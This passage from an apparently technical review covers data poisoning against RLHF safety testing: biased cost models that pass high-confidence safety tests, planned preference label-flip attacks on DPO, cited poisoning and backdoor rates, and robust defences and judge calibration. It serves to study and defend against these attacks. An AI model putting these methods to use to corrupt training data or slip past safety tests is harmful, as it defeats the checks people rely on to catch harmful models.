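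In the Seldonian algorithms described earlier, a safety test on clean data could reject a bad candidate even if an attacker had poisoned the data used for candidate selection. In HC-RLHF, candidate selection and the safety test use the same cost model. If it underrates the harm of some kind of answer, candidate selection can move towards such answers and the test will accept them. This is especially likely when people rate those answers as helpful, as they may when a language model complies with a dangerous request.

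Suppose a candidate's true average cost is 0.3 above the limit, with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker has made some common feature of its answers, such as a polite tone, look harmless, so the cost model scores each answer 0.5 too low. The measured average is then 0.2 below the limit. At δ = 0.1, the typical results are:

| Held-out prompts | Margin | Upper bound relative to the limit | Result |
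|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.06 above | Rejects |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 below | Approves |
| 400,000 | 0.004 | 0.196 below | Approves |

More test prompts make the test more likely to approve this harmful model, because they reduce the random error and leave the bias unchanged.

The paper's theorem still holds in this example. It assumes that the scores are independent, that their average follows a normal distribution, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It defines harm as the learned cost, so it holds whether or not the cost model is right. The guarantee therefore applies to the average score, and to actual harm only as far as the scores measure it.

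An attacker who can write only to the held-out prompts has a harder task, because no importance weight multiplies the effect of each added prompt. In the same example with an accurate cost model, they would have to add about 280 prompts (6.5% of the enlarged test set) whose answers score 5 below the limit.

An attacker may need to poison far fewer harmfulness comparisons if the subject is rare. Suppose 100 comparisons out of 100,000 compare one kind of dangerous advice with a harmless answer, and people judged the advice more harmful in 90 of them. The fitted difference in cost is ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2. Flipping 40 of those 90 labels, or 0.04% of the dataset, reduces it to zero. The effect on the average cost would be small if few prompts concern this subject, but a test of average cost would be poor at catching rare harms even with accurate scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian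 Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, but this doesn't help if the costs themselves are false.

The cost model has a weakness even without an attacker. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost fits the data equally well but can turn an approval into a rejection. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to push the costs of harmful and harmless answers apart. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so the comparisons don't give their limit of zero a fixed meaning.

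The other weakness is that the scores can differ from experts' judgements. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) finds that Safe RLHF's cost model heavily penalises certain words regardless of context. It attributes this to the number of comparisons, which outweigh the direct labels of harmfulness. Ten answers to one prompt produce 45 comparisons but only ten labels.

### Flipping preference labels

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies an attacker who changes only the labels that record which of two answers a person preferred. The attacker tries to make DPO learn a chosen policy by flipping as few labels as possible. The analysis covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features.

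The gradient determines how training changes the weights, and for these policies a flip changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current weights. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, and let p be the probability the current model gives to the recorded preference. The comparison contributes −β(1 − p)v to the gradient before the flip and βpv after it. The difference is always βv, so an attacker can calculate each flip's effect on the gradient before training starts.

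The attacker then needs a set of flips whose effects add up to the change that would make the target policy the best fit. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general. The paper offers a lattice method for small datasets and a faster greedy method for larger ones. It also proves that the number of flips must be at least the length of the required change divided by 2β. Finally, it gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can produce the target policy.

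The experiments used log-linear models and comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains people's preferences between written responses. The attacks flipped 7 of 50 labels in one test and 10 of 401 in another. In the smaller test, both methods found exactly the right seven flips, and the learned policy was about 19 times closer to the target than to the policy learned from clean data. But the experimenters built each target from a set of flips they had chosen, so they knew a solution existed. The tests show that the methods can find such a solution, but not how many flips it would take to make a large language model harmful.

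*SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models represent safety, summarises several earlier poisoning experiments on language models. In one, adding 0.5% poisoned data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. In another, flipping 0.3% of the preference labels was enough to manipulate a model and get past conventional defences.

According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, earlier theoretical work showed that an attacker who poisons a dataset by adding comparisons must add a number proportional to the dataset's size. The total amount by which Ma and colleagues' attack must change the recorded rewards grows in the same way.

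Flipping a preference label also has a fixed effect when the reward model is linear in its features, and a linear cost model has the same form. An attacker could therefore plan flips against a safety test's scores in much the same way. No published study appears to have tried this or attacked a high-confidence safety test for a language model in any other way.

### Defences with guarantees

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for this setting. The attacker can alter both the answers and the labels in a fraction η of the comparisons, and the user has to supply η. The method drops the fraction η of comparisons that fit worst while it estimates the rewards. It then usually computes a range of plausible rewards and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

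If the data cover every direction of the features well, the loss due to corruption grows almost in proportion to η. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it grows with √η or with the fourth root of η, which is 0.1 when η is 0.0001. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simple grid world and left language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* studies the same problem for several agents.

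Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider an attacker who can change only the labels, in less than half of the comparisons. For RLHF with a linear reward model, they prove that, with suitable settings,

loss ≤ constant × √(dκ) × (1/γ) × [ √η + √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) ]

Here d is the number of features, κ measures coverage and n is the number of comparisons. As in the bounds of Zhang and colleagues, more data shrink only the term without η, and with full coverage η replaces √η.

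The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, from about 10 when the limit on the reward weights is 2 to 150 when it is 5. It grows because a few flipped labels change the fitted rewards most where people nearly all agree. If 999 people out of 1,000 prefer one answer, the fitted difference in reward is 6.9, and flipping ten of their labels lowers it to 4.5. If people are evenly split, ten flips change the difference by only 0.04. Zhou and colleagues report that Mandal and colleagues' bound for full coverage did not show this factor because of an error in a proof. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper has an exponential factor in that bound.

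With full coverage, Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't require η. Without privacy protection, it is ordinary logistic regression, which works here because a false label can only be 0 or 1, so its influence is limited. The version for incomplete coverage requires η to determine how wide a range of rewards to consider.

They also find that protecting people's privacy can help the attacker. If each person flips their own answer with 27% probability (ε_DP = 1) and the attacker then alters the stored labels, the term with η more than doubles. This is because the method corrects for the random flips by magnifying the remaining signal, which also magnifies the false labels. By contrast, the certified defence of Liu and colleagues adds noise during training, which limits each record's influence.

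Yang, Xu and Lai, who designed the label-flip attack, also propose the newest defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They score each comparison by how much flipping its label could change the gradient, and the score is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. Their Trim-K method deletes the k comparisons with the highest scores, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight. The guarantee requires a log-linear policy whose weights stay within a bounded region, and a k at least as large as the number of flipped labels.

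The attacker may have flipped other comparisons, so deletion doesn't undo the attack as it does with forged trajectories. For N comparisons, let S be the sum of the k highest scores and s the next highest. The simplest form of the guarantee limits the error in the gradient to

S/N + k s/N + k s/(N − k)

In ordinary, undefended DPO, the effect of k flips is at most S/N, so this form of the guarantee is never better than having no defence. A tighter form could be better, depending on how much the deleted comparisons matter on clean data.

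Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels and measured how far the learned policy was from the one learned from clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary DPO and 0.018 with Trim-K. Against the greedy targeted attack, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model, trimming reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. With fewer flips, the defenses could do more harm than the attack because they also discard or discount genuine comparisons.

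A user with only poisoned data has no reliable way to choose a defence's settings, a problem that also affects the method of Ye and colleagues. *TPO* (2026) tests methods against an attacker who flips between 10% and 40% of the training comparisons, but it tunes each method on clean validation data.

### Checking the harm scores against verified labels

A user could fit the cost model with one of these defences and add the model's largest possible remaining error to the bound in the safety test. But the bounds on that error contain unknown constants or depend on quantities that are hard to measure, so checking the cost model against trustworthy human labels is more practical.

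Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to do this when an automatic judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. A small set of human labels reveals how often the judge flags harmful answers (its true positive rate, TPR) and harmless ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If the user permits a fraction A of harmful answers, the judge should flag fewer than

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × A

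The test lowers this threshold further to allow for sampling error, including the error in the two estimated rates.

Suppose a poisoned judge flags only 30% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time is flagged 3.9% of the time, which looks acceptable if the limit is 5%. But this judge would flag a model exactly at the limit only 2.45% of the time, so the corrected threshold is 2.45% and the model fails. With 10,000 judged answers and 1,000 human labels, 100 of them for harmful answers, allowing for sampling error lowers the threshold to about 1.8% if the risk of wrongly approving a bad model is set at 5%.

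The judge is now too inaccurate to be useful. A model with 3% harmful answers would get a flagged rate of 1.9% and fail, although it is well within the limit. A test using only the 1,000 human labels would approve a model with up to about 3.9% harmful answers in the sample, so it would usually approve this one. Feng and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be to improve on the human labels alone.

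The human labels have to come from people the attacker can't influence, and they have to cover the candidate's own answers. A judge that was accurate on an older model's answers may be wrong about the answers of a candidate trained to get low harm scores from that judge.
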